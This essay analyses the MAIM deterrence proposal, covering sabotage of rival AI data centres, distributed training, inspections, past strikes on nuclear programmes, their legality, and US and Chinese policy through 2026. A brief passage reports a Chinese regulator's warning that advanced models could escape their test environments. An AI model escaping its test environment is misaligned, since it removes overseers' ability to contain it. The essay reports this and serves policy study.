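The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presented a database of 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents in total. The five sites in the table now have almost twice as much together.

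Epoch estimates that its database covers only 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. The rest includes many smaller data centres that Epoch hasn't catalogued. RAND researchers say that an attacker who wanted to destroy most of America's AI computing power might well face hundreds of targets.

China has far less AI computing power to attack than the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. The top five American cloud companies together owned 71 percent, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power of Huawei's big site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 170 megawatts, which may double by early 2028. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the site's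 computing capacity at 7 percent of that of Colossus 2. China would therefore have a great many American data centres to disable, though it can find them easily. The United States would have fewer targets but more trouble finding them and learning what they do.

The two claims about sabotage partly concern different goals. To interrupt a particular recursion, a state might need to disable only the few sites one company is using, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to use hackers or insiders before missiles. Stopping a determined government from ever reaching superintelligence would require preventing the work from moving elsewhere. Suppose a leading laboratory uses a quarter of its country's AI chips, and an attack destroys three-quarters of the country's chips, including all of the laboratory's. If the government then gave the laboratory all the remaining chips, it would have as much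 computing power as before, though much of it would be in less convenient places.

New chips would also replace the lost ones. As another invented example, suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every ten months, and an attack destroys 90 percent of the stock but leaves the chip factories alone. If deliveries continue as planned, the country is back to its original level in about nine months. Recovery from losing half the stock would take about six months, so the much larger attack adds only about three months of delay.

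A real recovery would probably take longer, because the country would also have to replace buildings and power supplies, and investors might hesitate to pay for them. Blocking new chips as well could make the damage last, but a blockade alone would work slowly because existing chips would keep running. On this evidence, a state can probably delay a rival's project, but the 2025 paper's claim that sabotage is relatively easy doesn't hold for stopping a superpower that keeps rebuilding.

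### Training across several sites

MAIM is easier to enforce if frontier AI needs a few enormous data centres. Chips training the same model have to keep exchanging results, and chips that are far apart spend more time waiting for data. Companies have therefore put as many chips as possible in one place. But they are running short of places with enough power, and they can reduce the delays between distant chips with faster links or with training methods that exchange data less often.

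Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes training across several buildings and campuses as a growing focus for the industry. Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus, Ohio, each include several campuses. Spreading training out this way makes a project more robust, but campuses in the same region are still large and easy to find.

*China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, an article by Introl, a company in the data centre business, reports that in December 2025 China switched on a computing network that connects 40 cities with about 55,000 kilometres of optical fibre. It repeats the claim that the network is 98 percent as efficient as a single data centre. That figure may not hold for training a frontier model, because efficiency depends heavily on the task and such training is among the hardest tasks to spread over long distances.

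A recursion might be easier to spread out than a single training run. Much of AI research consists of separate experiments, and copies of an AI that does research could run these in different cities and share only the results. An attacker would then have to find many ordinary-looking data centres, each doing a small part of the work. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that a standoff based on sabotage is stable only if projects are highly visible and easy to sabotage. They think that both conditions probably hold while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change.

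### Security at the leading companies

Arnold agreed with Hendrycks and Khoja in 2025 that security at the laboratories was lax, though Arnold saw some signs of improvement. Companies don't publish full accounts of their defences, so outsiders can't measure how much has changed since.

In 2026, researchers were still asking for basic improvements to data centre security. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure*, published in June 2026, describes data centres as increasingly valuable targets for physical attack and calls on Congress to update their security rules. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Wildeford and Delaney doubted that MAIM would work, also warns in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that China and Russia may try to steal from American AI data centres or sabotage the systems that run in them.

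Much better protection is possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities that could protect AI models from the most capable foreign states, and says companies could build them now with proven technology. The design divides the facility into strictly separated parts and includes links that carry data in only one direction. It is for inference (running a finished model), not for training new ones. Inference is a large part of what a recursion would need, since thousands of AI systems would be doing research at once, but they would also need somewhere to train and test the models they designed.

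### Why defenders of MAIM want projects left exposed

Hardening a project can mean burying it, which the 2025 paper describes as slow and expensive, or dispersing it, hiding it or defending its networks. Each makes sabotage less likely to succeed, and some also make the project harder to watch. Security that keeps out thieves also keeps out spies who might have reported that nothing alarming was going on inside. In the false-alarm example, the rival's analysts would then raise more false alarms and miss more real threats.

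Hardening also gives a rival a reason to attack before the work is finished, as the 2025 paper warned. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want projects to stay "visible and vulnerable", and predict that a race between opaque, heavily hardened projects would lead to panic.

The policy requires security that stops terrorists but not rival states, and a company probably could not keep its defences at that level for long. Hacking tools that only governments have today may be available to criminals in a few years, and an employee who sells secrets may not know who is buying them. A company that leaves a weakness for a foreign intelligence service can't control who else finds it.

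Companies also have commercial reasons to protect their models, and a government would find it hard to tell voters it was leaving its most valuable industry open to Chinese sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient instead, as does Mazarr. If American policy follows their advice, or that of the American Security Project, the second factual claim behind MAIM will become less true.

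### What inspections could establish

Better verification could reduce false alarms without relying on bad security. Hendrycks and Khoja list location checks and AI-assisted inspections of data centres, and describe the work on them as "early yet promising".

A trusted server can check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds, or five each way, can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because ordinary network delays could explain it. Such checks could show that a chip sold to a company in Malaysia was still in the region, but not what it was computing or who was renting it. They would cover only chips whose makers and owners took part.

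Inspectors would need more evidence to learn how a state uses its chips. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a certain size. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare these with lists of known chips, and could ask for access to a site if it found discrepancies. Chips might also use cryptography to certify how a company had used them without revealing its training methods. Daley presents this as a deliberately demanding test case, and no such agreement exists.

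Even if this worked, it would leave gaps that matter for MAIM. The agreement would cover only certain chips, so a state could evade it by using others. A better algorithm could make a run below the size limit as powerful as one above it. A recursion of many small experiments might never include a run that anyone had to declare. The red line depends on whether people or AIs are making the decisions, and computing records could show that a company was doing a great deal of AI research but not which of them was directing it.

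The inspections would also reveal secrets. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one state can expose the other's weaknesses. Better analysis software makes this problem worse for AI, since inspectors could use it to infer more from the same records. If the two sides limit what inspectors see, they must accept more uncertainty, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand further access.

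Daley thinks that states are most likely to accept such monitoring if neither side expects a temporary lead to become permanent. MAIM assumes nearly the opposite, in which case the leader would gain little from giving its rivals a warning. Threatening sabotage to make the leader accept monitoring is circular in the way Abecassis described.

Technology can't settle how much uncertainty is acceptable. In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from a technical measurement. The two governments never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors. A treaty on AI could fail in a similar way if it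 covered the huge data centres that satellites can already see and left out the small or hidden ones.

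## Past attacks on weapons programmes and how law judged them

In 1964, American officials were considering an attack on China's nuclear programme but misunderstood its production sites. They knew of two plants, and thought that the one at Baotou was a plutonium reactor and the one at Lanzhou was unfinished. In fact, China was building its plutonium reactor elsewhere, and the bomb it tested that October used enriched uranium, which Lanzhou was designed to make.

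### The United States and China's first bomb

President John F. Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reports that he talked of sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy China's nuclear plants. His officials started contingency plans for air attacks and considered a raid by commandos from Taiwan. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* adds that the options included small nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* that McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and his successor, wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike.

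In *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (1964), the State Department planner Robert Johnson estimated that an attack would stop production for four or five years at best. The United States would then have to decide whether to attack again in worse conditions. A longer delay would mean destroying laboratories and probably eliminating the scientists too, and nobody could identify a laboratory in an aerial photograph. Johnson also expected that China would put air defences around its plants if it had any advance warning. MAIM has the same difficulty because it calls for states to make clear beforehand that they are ready to attack.

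In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers opposed an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear programme by the United States alone, according to a memo published in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001). The Soviet Union had refused to help, an election was approaching, and Johnson did not want a war with China. China tested its first bomb on October 16.

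Hendrycks and colleagues cite these deliberations to show that fear of a rising rival makes leaders consider preventive attack. The documents support this, but they also show a government deciding against an attack when it had an enormous nuclear arsenal and its rival had none. It held back partly because Robert Johnson forecast, correctly, that a nuclear China would be cautious. A government that expected to lose its independence to a rival's superintelligence would not have that reason for restraint.

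### Israel's strike on Osirak

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and destroyed Israel. Iranian aircraft had attacked the reactor the previous September, early in the Iran-Iraq War, but had done little damage.

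Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak destroyed Iraq's most important nuclear site, and France refused to help the programme any further (Fuhrmann and Kreps, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, 2012). The raid's longer-term effect is disputed. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), writes that Iraq meant to use Osirak to gain know-how, not to make plutonium for weapons. In her account, the raid set off a much more determined effort, and by the 1991 Gulf War Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. During that war, American bombers missed some Iraqi nuclear sites because the United States did not know they existed.

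Iraq did not retaliate at the time because it was at war with Iran. Libya wanted to bomb Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, but Iraq and the Soviet Union showed little interest in helping. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona in 1991 but missed.

Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage will push states to accept inspections. But Iraq's Osirak reactor was already under international inspection when Israel bombed it, and Iraq responded by hiding its nuclear work. Inspectors got much wider access only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

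### Stuxnet and other covert sabotage

The Stuxnet worm, which security researchers discovered in 2010, broke centrifuges at Natanz in Iran while the operators' instruments showed nothing wrong. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially admitted it. The aim was to slow Iran's enrichment without bombing. Iran replaced about a thousand broken centrifuges, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

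No war followed. American prosecutors later charged Iranians over a series of cyberattacks on American banks, which may have been partly a response, though Iran was also angry about sanctions. The worm spread to computers far from Natanz, which is how outsiders found it. A state that used similar malware to sabotage an AI project could also lose control of it, and would probably need a new method for the next attempt.

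There is also a precedent for sabotage against a nuclear superpower. In the early 1980s, the CIA learned from a Soviet source which Western technology the KGB was trying to steal, and arranged for the KGB to obtain faulty chips and designs. Gus Weiss, a White House official who worked on the scheme, later wrote that these had disrupted Soviet factories and military equipment. The Soviet Union is not known to have retaliated, and it had little standing to complain about technology it had stolen. The episode supports the claim that great powers will use the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder against each other. However, making theft less rewarding was a much smaller aim than stopping a programme that Moscow considered vital.

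### The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, three months after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, Hendrycks and Khoja described MAIM as "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". By the usual definition, the strikes were preventive rather than preemptive, because Iran was not about to launch a nuclear attack.

Israel attacked first, on June 13, 2025, bombing buildings and killing several nuclear scientists. On June 22 the United States struck three Iranian nuclear sites, Fordow, Natanz and Esfahan. China condemned the U.S. attack the same day in its *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2025). Iran gave warning and then fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire began within two days.

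An early American intelligence assessment found that the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Before the strikes, Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute, a think tank, predicted that Iran would probably try to rebuild at hidden or deeply buried sites, and that the attackers might have to strike again over the following months and years.

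Eight months later, on February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began a much larger war. By the end of March they had hit a heavy water plant at Arak and the Khondab reactor, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities* (2026). Israel had already bombed the reactor in June 2025. Iran had shown restraint after the first campaign, but this time its retaliation was much wider and included the attacks on Amazon's data centres in March. A government that relied on Iran's first response to judge the risks of the second campaign would have badly underestimated them.

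The Iranian case is strong evidence that states will sabotage and bomb a rival's technology if they fear it enough, but weaker evidence that threatening to do so deters the rival. American and Israeli leaders had threatened force for well over a decade, and Iran went on enriching uranium. The threats may have had some effect, since American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003, and Iran had not built a bomb by June 2025. But it moved steadily closer to being able to build one, and an AI company could approach a recursion in the same gradual way.

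The attack also came while Iran was negotiating with the United States. A state has little reason to stay below a red line if it expects to be attacked anyway, so MAIM needs a believable promise not to attack states that comply, as well as a believable threat.

The largest difference is in power. Iran had no nuclear weapons and few ways to harm the American mainland, whereas China and the United States could destroy each other's cities. MAIM also relies on the trailing state to stop the leader, which often means the weaker state attacking the stronger. *Unfair Fights* uses a bargaining model of war to argue that a large initial gap in power makes preventive conflict more likely, and that a rising state drawing level with its rival is not especially dangerous. If this is right, the United States was more likely to attack Iran than the United States and China would be to attack each other.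 A sudden jump to superintelligence might still frighten a near-equal state more than any nuclear programme has.

### How often states attack, and whom

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps studied all the cases they could identify between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear sites in a country without nuclear weapons. Three things made this more likely:

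- The two states had a history of violent conflict.
- The state with the nuclear programme was highly autocratic.
- The two states' foreign policy interests diverged.

The prospect of military retaliation did not deter attackers, and fear of international condemnation did not seem to matter either. In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran part of Fuhrmann and Kreps's analysis with the original data and code, and got the same result for violent conflict. This confirms that part of the calculation, but it doesn't show that the cases were well chosen.

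Actual attacks on nuclear programmes are rare. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines 16 between 1942 and 2007. Most took place during wars, and in 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two in peacetime, Israel's raids on Osirak and, in 2007, on a Syrian reactor. The peacetime strikes modestly delayed the targets' programmes. The wartime strikes were less effective, because attackers missed or did not know where the important sites were.

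Governments have come close to attacking more often than they have attacked. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1967. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help attack a South African nuclear plant, but the United States did not agree. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but India called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks war would have been possible, and perhaps likely, if India had attacked.

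In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps considered an attack on Iran less likely than press coverage suggested, partly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it. Iran and Israel fired missiles at each other's territory in 2024, and Israel attacked the nuclear sites the next year. This fits their finding that such attacks are more likely between states that have been in violent conflict, though one case can't prove it.

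The three factors apply unevenly to the United States and China. The two countries fought each other in Korea and their interests diverge, but only China is an autocracy. Every strike in Fuhrmann's survey on a state without nuclear weapons had a non-democratic target. An American attack on a Chinese project would therefore fit the pattern better than a Chinese attack on an American one, although MAIM needs deterrence to work in both directions.

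States have hardly ever attacked the nuclear programme of a country that already had the bomb. The only such attack Fuhrmann reports is Iraq's missile fire at Dimona. Some American officials called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites during a border conflict in 1969. Nazi Germany is the only great power whose nuclear programme has been attacked, and it had no bomb and was already fighting a world war. British commandos failed to reach a heavy water plant in occupied Norway in 1942, and bombers set back its production by a few months in 1943. In 1944, saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water and equipment away from the plant.

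In June 2025, Ukrainian drones damaged Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. So a nuclear arsenal does not protect all of a state's strategic assets from attack. But Ukraine had been fighting an invasion for more than three years, and its aim was to reduce Russian air attacks, not to stop a weapons programme.

The statistical finding that retaliation doesn't deter attackers is weak evidence about MAIM because it comes from attacks on states that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. China could be willing to risk retaliation from a state like Iraq but not from the United States.

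Horschig (2024), in *Turning a Blind Eye*, assembled a dataset of preventive attacks on nuclear programmes from 1942 to 2023, including covert operations, and found a rising trend. Assassination was the most common method, followed by airstrikes, sabotage and cyberattacks. The escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* does not include killing researchers. If governments followed the nuclear pattern, AI researchers might be in danger well before any government fired a missile at a data centre.

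### The Charter and the Caroline

The United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers hold that a state must wait until the attack has begun, while others accept self-defence against an imminent attack.

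Supporters of the second view rely on a dispute from 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show that its need for self-defence was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that its response was proportionate. Lawyers still use these requirements of necessity, imminence and proportionality.

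Israel argued that it had bombed Osirak in self-defence. The Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously for Resolution 487, which strongly condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. The Council said that Iraq was entitled to redress but imposed no sanctions. The danger Begin had described was still some way off, which makes it hard to fit into Webster's formula.

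The strikes that delayed nuclear programmes came well before any threat was imminent, when international law gives an attacker the least support. *Attacking the Atom* calls this a paradox. A state that waits until it has a better case for self-defence may find that the programme is too advanced to stop.

The United States and Britain have argued for a looser idea of imminence, under which a state may act in its last window of opportunity to prevent an attack, even if the time and place of the attack are unknown. This would help a state that was about to lose its chance to stop a recursion. But a lead in AI is not an attack, and the argument still assumes that somebody is planning one.

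### When a cyber operation counts as force

The UN Charter predates cyber operations, and the most widely used guide to applying it to them is the *Tallinn Manual*, written by international lawyers at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre. It treats a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical use of force. The lawyers who wrote the first edition agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force, because it broke machines. They disagreed about whether it was serious enough to be an armed attack, which would have given Iran the right to defend itself with force.

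An operation that destroys only data or money is harder to classify. The Dutch government has said it can't rule out treating a cyber operation with very serious financial or economic effects as force, and France doesn't require physical damage. Other governments have been less specific. An attacker could ruin a training run worth billions of dollars without damaging any hardware, and lawyers would disagree about whether that was a use of force.

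### The legality of a maiming attack

Spying is the easiest step on the escalation ladder to justify legally. International law has no general ban on peacetime espionage, although the methods spies use may break other rules, and nearly every country punishes foreign spies.

Covert sabotage that only makes a model perform badly would probably fall below the threshold of force. It could still violate the rival's sovereignty, or the rule against coercing a state in matters it is free to decide. The attacker might call the sabotage a countermeasure, a normally unlawful act that a state may take in response to another state's breach of law, as long as it does not use force. But no treaty forbids building superintelligence, so there would be no breach to respond to. A treaty banning unsupervised recursion would make it a breach, which would give limited sabotage a much better legal basis.

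The attacker could also plead necessity. Under the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state may be excused for breaking an obligation if that was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. This plea fits the danger of losing control of an AI better than self-defence does, since an accident is not an armed attack. But a state can't plead necessity if it helped to create the peril, which might rule out a government that was also racing to build advanced AI. Most lawyers also think that necessity can't excuse the use of force.

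An overt cyberattack that disabled a data centre would count as a use of force if it wrecked equipment, and almost certainly if it cut off power to a city and people died. An attack that caused only a brief outage probably would not. Placing data centres far from cities, as the 2025 paper recommends, would therefore make an attack less serious in law as well as less harmful.

A missile strike would clearly be a use of force, and the country it hit could very likely claim self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as a proportionate response to a bid for complete power, and say that such a bid could itself be considered an act of war. But the UN Charter's self-defence exception requires an armed attack, and a bid for power is not enough. MAIM also depends on a recursion slow enough for rivals to disrupt, while the *Caroline* formula allows force only when a state has no time to deliberate.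 Because the escalation ladder includes milder measures, missiles would be easiest to justify if those had failed and the rival was about to use its AI in an attack.

Broader hostilities would be the hardest to justify, because self-defence permits only what is needed to stop an attack. Even the threat may be unlawful, because the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that threatening force is illegal if using it would be. A government that followed the 2025 paper and announced that it might bomb a rival's data centres could therefore violate the UN Charter even if it never attacked. The same opinion left open whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in self-defence when its survival was at stake. A defender of MAIM might build on that, but the court was still discussing self-defence.

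### How other states respond

China and Russia took a strict view of the law when Iran was attacked. In *Iranian Nuclear Issue* (2026), China's Foreign Ministry says that attacks on Iran's inspected nuclear sites violate the UN Charter and the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Russia's Foreign Ministry called the February 2026 attack unprovoked aggression (The Washington Times, 2026). Either government would have to abandon its argument about the Charter to justify bombing an American data centre. China's objection based on inspections would not apply to AI, because no international agency inspects data centres.

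The Security Council condemned Israel, but it is unlikely to restrain the United States, China or Russia, because each can veto a resolution condemning it. Horschig finds that other states have mostly responded to attacks on nuclear programmes with words alone, and that their response depends heavily on whether the victim complains. Syria bulldozed the remains of its reactor after Israel's raid in 2007, and few leaders condemned the attack. An AI company that mistakes sabotage for a software bug will not complain, and a government that discovers the sabotage might keep quiet to hide how weak its security was.

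## How governments have behaved since the proposal

Governments may hide sabotage, but they can't easily hide everything they would do if they took MAIM seriously. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" facing AI superpowers. If they are right, governments should be doing four things:

1. watching rival AI projects closely
2. preparing ways to disrupt them
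3. telling rivals what they would not tolerate
4. holding back their own projects for fear of sabotage

The list leaves out actual attacks because successful deterrence would make them unnecessary. The first two items, spying and preparing cyberattacks, are weak evidence. Governments spy on most important foreign technologies and prepare cyberattacks for many kinds of conflict, so they would probably do both even if nobody feared superintelligence. A public threat against a rival's AI research would be much stronger evidence, as would a slowdown that a government blamed on the risk of foreign attack.

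### Spying on rival projects

In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the director of national intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information about foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness. The order, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), covers everything from chips to applications and AI policy. This fits the first prediction, but the order is far broader than MAIM needs. An agency could carry it out by studying Chinese chip factories and military software, without checking whether a laboratory was close to an intelligence recursion.

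The best-known espionage case also fits the proposal only imperfectly. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. Prosecutors said he had secretly been working with two Chinese technology companies. The stolen files would help someone build similar machines, but a government trying to find out whether Google was close to superintelligence would want to know what its researchers were testing and how much of the work they had handed to AI.

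China's Ministry of State Security, which runs both foreign espionage and counterintelligence, also worries about leaks. The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the ministry warned that services relaying Chinese users' requests to American models such as Claude and GPT could send personal and other data out of the country. That is a normal concern for a counterintelligence service and has little to do with the progress of China's own AI projects.

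### Preparing to disrupt them

American agencies said in February 2024 that Chinese state hackers had broken into the networks of energy, water and transport companies, apparently to be able to disrupt their services in a crisis. Data centres depend on some of these services, so China may already have part of what it would need for an overt cyberattack on an AI project. But The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials, at a meeting the previous December, had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, which would mean that China prepared these attacks for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

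The United States has also openly expanded its cyber operations. In August 2026, Trump signed a memorandum allowing federal law enforcement to use cyber tools against criminal groups abroad, with help from private companies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). The programme could train people who later work on other targets, but its stated purpose is to stop criminals who attack Americans.

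Trump's June order is more informative about defence. He told agencies to help AI companies protect their most advanced technology by sharing intelligence about threats, vetting staff and improving the physical and cyber security of data centres. He also asked for a plan to build highly secure computing facilities for the government's own use. Fear of either sabotage or theft could explain these measures. The only attack the White House names in its instructions on protecting companies is "malicious distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one.

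Whatever the motive, these measures go against the 2025 paper's suggestion that states agree not to fortify their AI projects. If the measures succeed, China will find it harder to sabotage American projects, and MAIM's supporters will have to find another way to reassure China.

### Export controls as a form of sabotage

In his April 2025 essay for MIRI, Abecassis asked why there were not already threats or sabotage "beyond export controls" aimed at stopping AI progress. He left the question to later research, which he thought should identify what would lead the United States or China to start making such threats.

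The exception he allowed is large. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, which has probably slowed Chinese developers more than anything else Washington has openly done. But unlike a MAIM threat, the controls apply whether or not a Chinese laboratory is near a recursion. They make AI development more expensive for China, but because it can't escape them by staying below a red line, they give it no reason to avoid the most dangerous kind.

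The US government has also been willing to relax its controls on chip exports for money. In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 was much more powerful than the chips Nvidia had previously been allowed to sell there. Supporters of such sales hoped to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That aim is sensible in a long commercial rivalry, but the sales would be a strange risk for a president to take if he thought a few more chips could let China dominate the United States.

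### The Chinese minister's warning

China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, gave a warning about AI in an article for a magazine published by China's internet regulator. His warning was narrower than the political scientist Seva Gunitsky's description of it in *We're all going to die?* (September 2026), which said that Chen had just described American AI as a serious risk to Chinese infrastructure. Gunitsky's description might suggest that China was starting to draw a red line.

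The Chinese text appears in JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), whose title refers to six risks from AI. Chen names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in hacking, in which AI finds software flaws in bulk and automates attacks. He writes that some countries and organisations can now carry out complex attacks quickly and cheaply, and that this endangers China's critical information infrastructure. He is worried about what people can do with existing models, and doesn't mention an American project to build superintelligence.

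Chen's other five risks are political subversion, espionage and data leaks, foreign technological monopoly, disruption to social governance, and changes in warfare. Loss of control over a very powerful AI is not one of the six, although Gunitsky notes that the internet regulator warned around the same time about advanced models escaping their test environments.

Chen's remedies are mostly domestic. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists better coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a platform for monitoring risks, research on chips and software, and new laws. None of these would slow an American project. Chen also condemns "hegemonism and technological barriers" and wants countries to share their advances. If Chen thought American research threatened China's survival, there would be more reason to demand that it stop than to ask for a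 share of the results.

Chen, China's top intelligence official, opens by describing AI as "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers", as translated by Cowhig (2026) in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. He had already written in April in Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theory journal, that military AI was becoming a key front in that rivalry, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026). So he shares some of the fears behind MAIM, but his public response is to defend China's networks and catch up.

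Gunitsky also doubts that theories of nuclear deterrence apply to AI. Nuclear deterrence worked because every state had cities and people that an enemy could destroy, and a misaligned AI has neither. This is a good objection to deterring an AI system, but MAIM is a threat against the governments and companies that build such systems, which have plenty to lose.

### Chinese responses to Cold War reasoning

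Researchers at RAND, MIRI and IAPS began using the term MAIM within weeks of the proposal, but officials could reason in the same way without using it. The public text of Trump's June order contains neither the term nor any threat to disrupt a foreign AI project.

In an October 2026 essay, *智能新时代，缘何固守博弈旧思维？*, Li Yan accused some countries of using the power logic of the Cold War to turn AI into a bargaining chip (Li, 2026). Li directs research on technology and cybersecurity at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that foreign analysts link to the Ministry of State Security. Li was criticising chip controls, investment bans and exclusive alliances, and did not mention MAIM. But Li rejects export controls as Cold War thinking, and so would be unlikely to welcome a doctrine modelled on MAD.

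Li's essay lists a possible loss of control over general-purpose AI among the risks that cross borders, and it argues that no country can predict or control the technology alone. Li concludes that the United States and China should compete with restraint and explore the unknown together. Hendrycks and colleagues start from a similar fear but conclude that states will threaten one another. The main effect of that fear can't be both cooperation and threats, unless threats are how the two countries come to cooperate.

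### Whether anyone is holding back

The evidence fits the fourth prediction least well. The American AI plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*, and in his introduction Trump calls for unchallenged technological dominance. That November he launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up science with AI, and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. According to the White House, he promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries" in his June 2026 order. Leaders who feared that a bid for dominance would provoke an attack would probably use more restrained language.

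On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the force's name does not indicate the kind of project that Hendrycks and colleagues warned against. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes a task force meant to coordinate federal work to keep the American lead and protect Americans' interests. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, and it will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies.

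A spy chief in charge of AI policy could become important if the government wanted to watch or disrupt foreign projects, but Trump's description of the task force doesn't include that job. The week before, AI executives had signed a voluntary accord at the White House that in effect left them to police themselves. To stay below a red line, the government would eventually need to stop a company that wanted to cross it, and a voluntary accord gives the government little power to do so.

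Chinese companies have been equally open. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute, cites this as one sign that the Chinese party-state now regards general intelligence as attainable and necessary. It warns against treating Chinese policy's heavy focus on practical applications as evidence that Beijing is indifferent to AGI.

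Mazarr took a different view in early 2026, writing that "neither side seems to be thinking this way". He argued that American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. They also think open models, though weaker, will win China influence around the world.

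The two accounts can be reconciled, because China could want AGI badly without believing that the United States is about to win a decisive victory. MAIM depends on that belief. Chen's article, published months after Mazarr's essay, mostly supports him, because Chen describes continuing threats to China but no approaching deadline.

American leaders sometimes express the fear of a rival's AI that MAIM assumes. Asked about pausing AI in a May 2025 interview with The New York Times, Vice President JD Vance worried that China would not pause and that Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese-run AI. He treated this as a reason to keep going. In the earlier arithmetic, fear of a rival counts against holding back, and it appears in the public record much more often than fear of sabotage does.

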